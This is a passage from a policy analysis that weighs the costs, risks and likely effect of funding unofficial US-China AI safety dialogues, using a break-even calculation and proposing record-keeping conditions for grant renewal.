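Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, says that assessors count costs a project imposes on others, such as collaborators' time. Dialogues take a lot of that time. Thirty-two people signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai after a four-day meeting. Including a day each for travel, they gave up 160 working days in total. At an assumed $2,000 a day, their time was worth $320,000, slightly more than Packard's grant that year. A senior researcher's time at a frontier company would be worth much more.

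Founders Pledge defends spending on business-class flights, good hotels and, where appropriate, alcohol. It argues that senior people may not come otherwise, and that they speak more frankly at the bar than in the official sessions. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from organisers and participants, who benefit from the spending.

Dialogues carry political risks too. One person told Founders Pledge that some are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security. A participant might also bring home an exaggerated account of a rival's abilities and make a race worse. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised diplomacy a crime, so organisers have to be clear that they don't represent the government. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers keep officials informed and debrief participants on what to believe.

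A declaration might also relieve pressure for binding rules. Nobody has shown that this happened after Bletchley or Seoul, but a funder should still allow for a small chance of it. The risk is lower for a private dialogue that publishes nothing, because ministers have no text to cite.

### A break-even calculation

A grant is justified if the change in probability it causes, multiplied by the value of the result, exceeds what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Without that comparison, almost any dialogue looks worth funding. If a useful US-China agreement on AI were worth $1 billion, a $300,000 grant would pay for itself by raising the chance of one by 0.03 percentage points, but many other projects would pay for themselves too.

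In 2025, for example, Packard gave IDAIS $300,000, and Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, $150,000 for a government placement in AI and biosecurity. One dialogue grant therefore costs as much as two placements. Suppose each placement has a 2% chance of causing one useful improvement in American policy, so two would cause 0.04 improvements on average. If an agreement between both governments is worth ten such improvements, the dialogue has to raise the chance of an agreement by 0.04 ÷ 10, or 0.4 percentage points, to match the two placements.

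The table shows how this threshold changes. The third column doubles the cost to allow for participants' time. The fourth adds a 0.2-point chance that the dialogue prevents something as valuable as the agreement, such as a binding rule. All the probabilities and relative values are assumptions.

| Value of an agreement, in single-country improvements | Needed increase, counting the grant only | With participants' time | With time and risk of harm |
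|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 4 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| 50 | 0.08 points | 0.16 points | 0.36 points |

If placements worked 10% of the time instead of 2%, the thresholds in the second and third columns would be five times as high. Comparing the dialogue with technical research gives a similar result. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* describes a $100,000 grant for a professor's work on controlling AI. If three such projects each had a 1% chance of producing something as useful as one policy improvement, and an agreement were worth ten improvements, the threshold would be 0.3 percentage points.

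The effect of a dialogue is harder to estimate. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found that combining official and unofficial mediation was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. It considers this weak evidence, because the conflicts that attract unofficial mediators may differ from those that don't. Taken at face value, if we assume official talks alone have a 10% chance of success, all the unofficial dialogues together would raise it to 12%. Divided equally among the twelve dialogues in Concordia AI's count, the extra 2 percentage points come to about 0.17 points each.

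At that rate, an average dialogue is not worth funding if an agreement is worth ten improvements. If an agreement is worth fifty, the dialogue justifies the grant and barely covers participants' time, but it is not worth funding once the funder allows for harm. This estimate is generous because a dialogue usually needs several grants. At Founders Pledge's prices, the 14 Brookings-Tsinghua rounds would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.2 million, though some took place online.

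A funder can choose a better-than-average dialogue. One whose participants regularly brief both governments might do a quarter of the unofficial work, which would be worth 0.5 points. That would justify a single grant even if an agreement is worth only ten improvements, but it wouldn't justify the grant and the participants' time together. Even an excellent dialogue adds little if governments would have reached the agreement anyway, as they very probably would have with the 2026 incident channel.

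On the same assumptions, the $35 million spent on Bletchley would have paid for about 230 placements, which would have led to between four and five improvements. The International AI Safety Report alone might be worth as much as those improvements. The comparison is also unfair to the summit, because nobody could have found 230 suitable experts and government posts at once.

Whether a dialogue grant displaces other work also depends on how scarce money is. Founders Pledge's fund gave away $1.7 million in 2025 and still had $7.5 million in December, so paying for a dialogue didn't force it to cancel a placement. Dialogues have few other donors. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. By contrast, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*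 records a single $28.7 million grant over three years, largely to expand a technical research team. Each grant to a dialogue therefore matters more, because a dialogue that loses its main donor may end.

Other work is short of money too. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens identifies policy advocacy and communication as neglected. IT-Online reported that the scientists at the Venice dialogue wanted philanthropists to help fund research on verification. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors gave $598,000 to TamperSec, which develops hardware security for verification. The fund's general support for the Safe AI Forum two years earlier was almost the same amount. Outsiders will find it much easier to check whether the hardware works than whether dialogues do.

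### What funders could ask for

Founders Pledge is still unsure how to offer several years of funding while holding organisers to account, and asks whether grants could depend on markers of success. Paying for visible success could backfire, because organisers would have reason to choose easy topics and claim credit for decisions that officials had already made. A better condition for renewal would be that organisers keep records from which someone else can judge the dialogue:

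- Before the first session, they write down who might act differently, by when, and how likely this is with and without the dialogue.
- They record what those governments or companies have already planned.
- They keep a dated log of whom they briefed and what they proposed, which the funder can keep sealed for several years if necessary.
- After 6 and 18 months, an interviewer whom the organisers did not choose questions the officials they briefed.
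- They report the full cost, including the days that participants gave up.

At 5–10% of the budget, this would cost $15,000 to $30,000 on a $300,000 grant. Funders could help by publishing their reasons when they renew, reduce or end support. They would also need to allow enough time for the 18-month interviews. Coefficient Giving usually starts with grants of one or two years, and the interviews would be ready before a two-year grant ended. Packard's grants last 12 months, so it would have to decide on renewal without the interviews.
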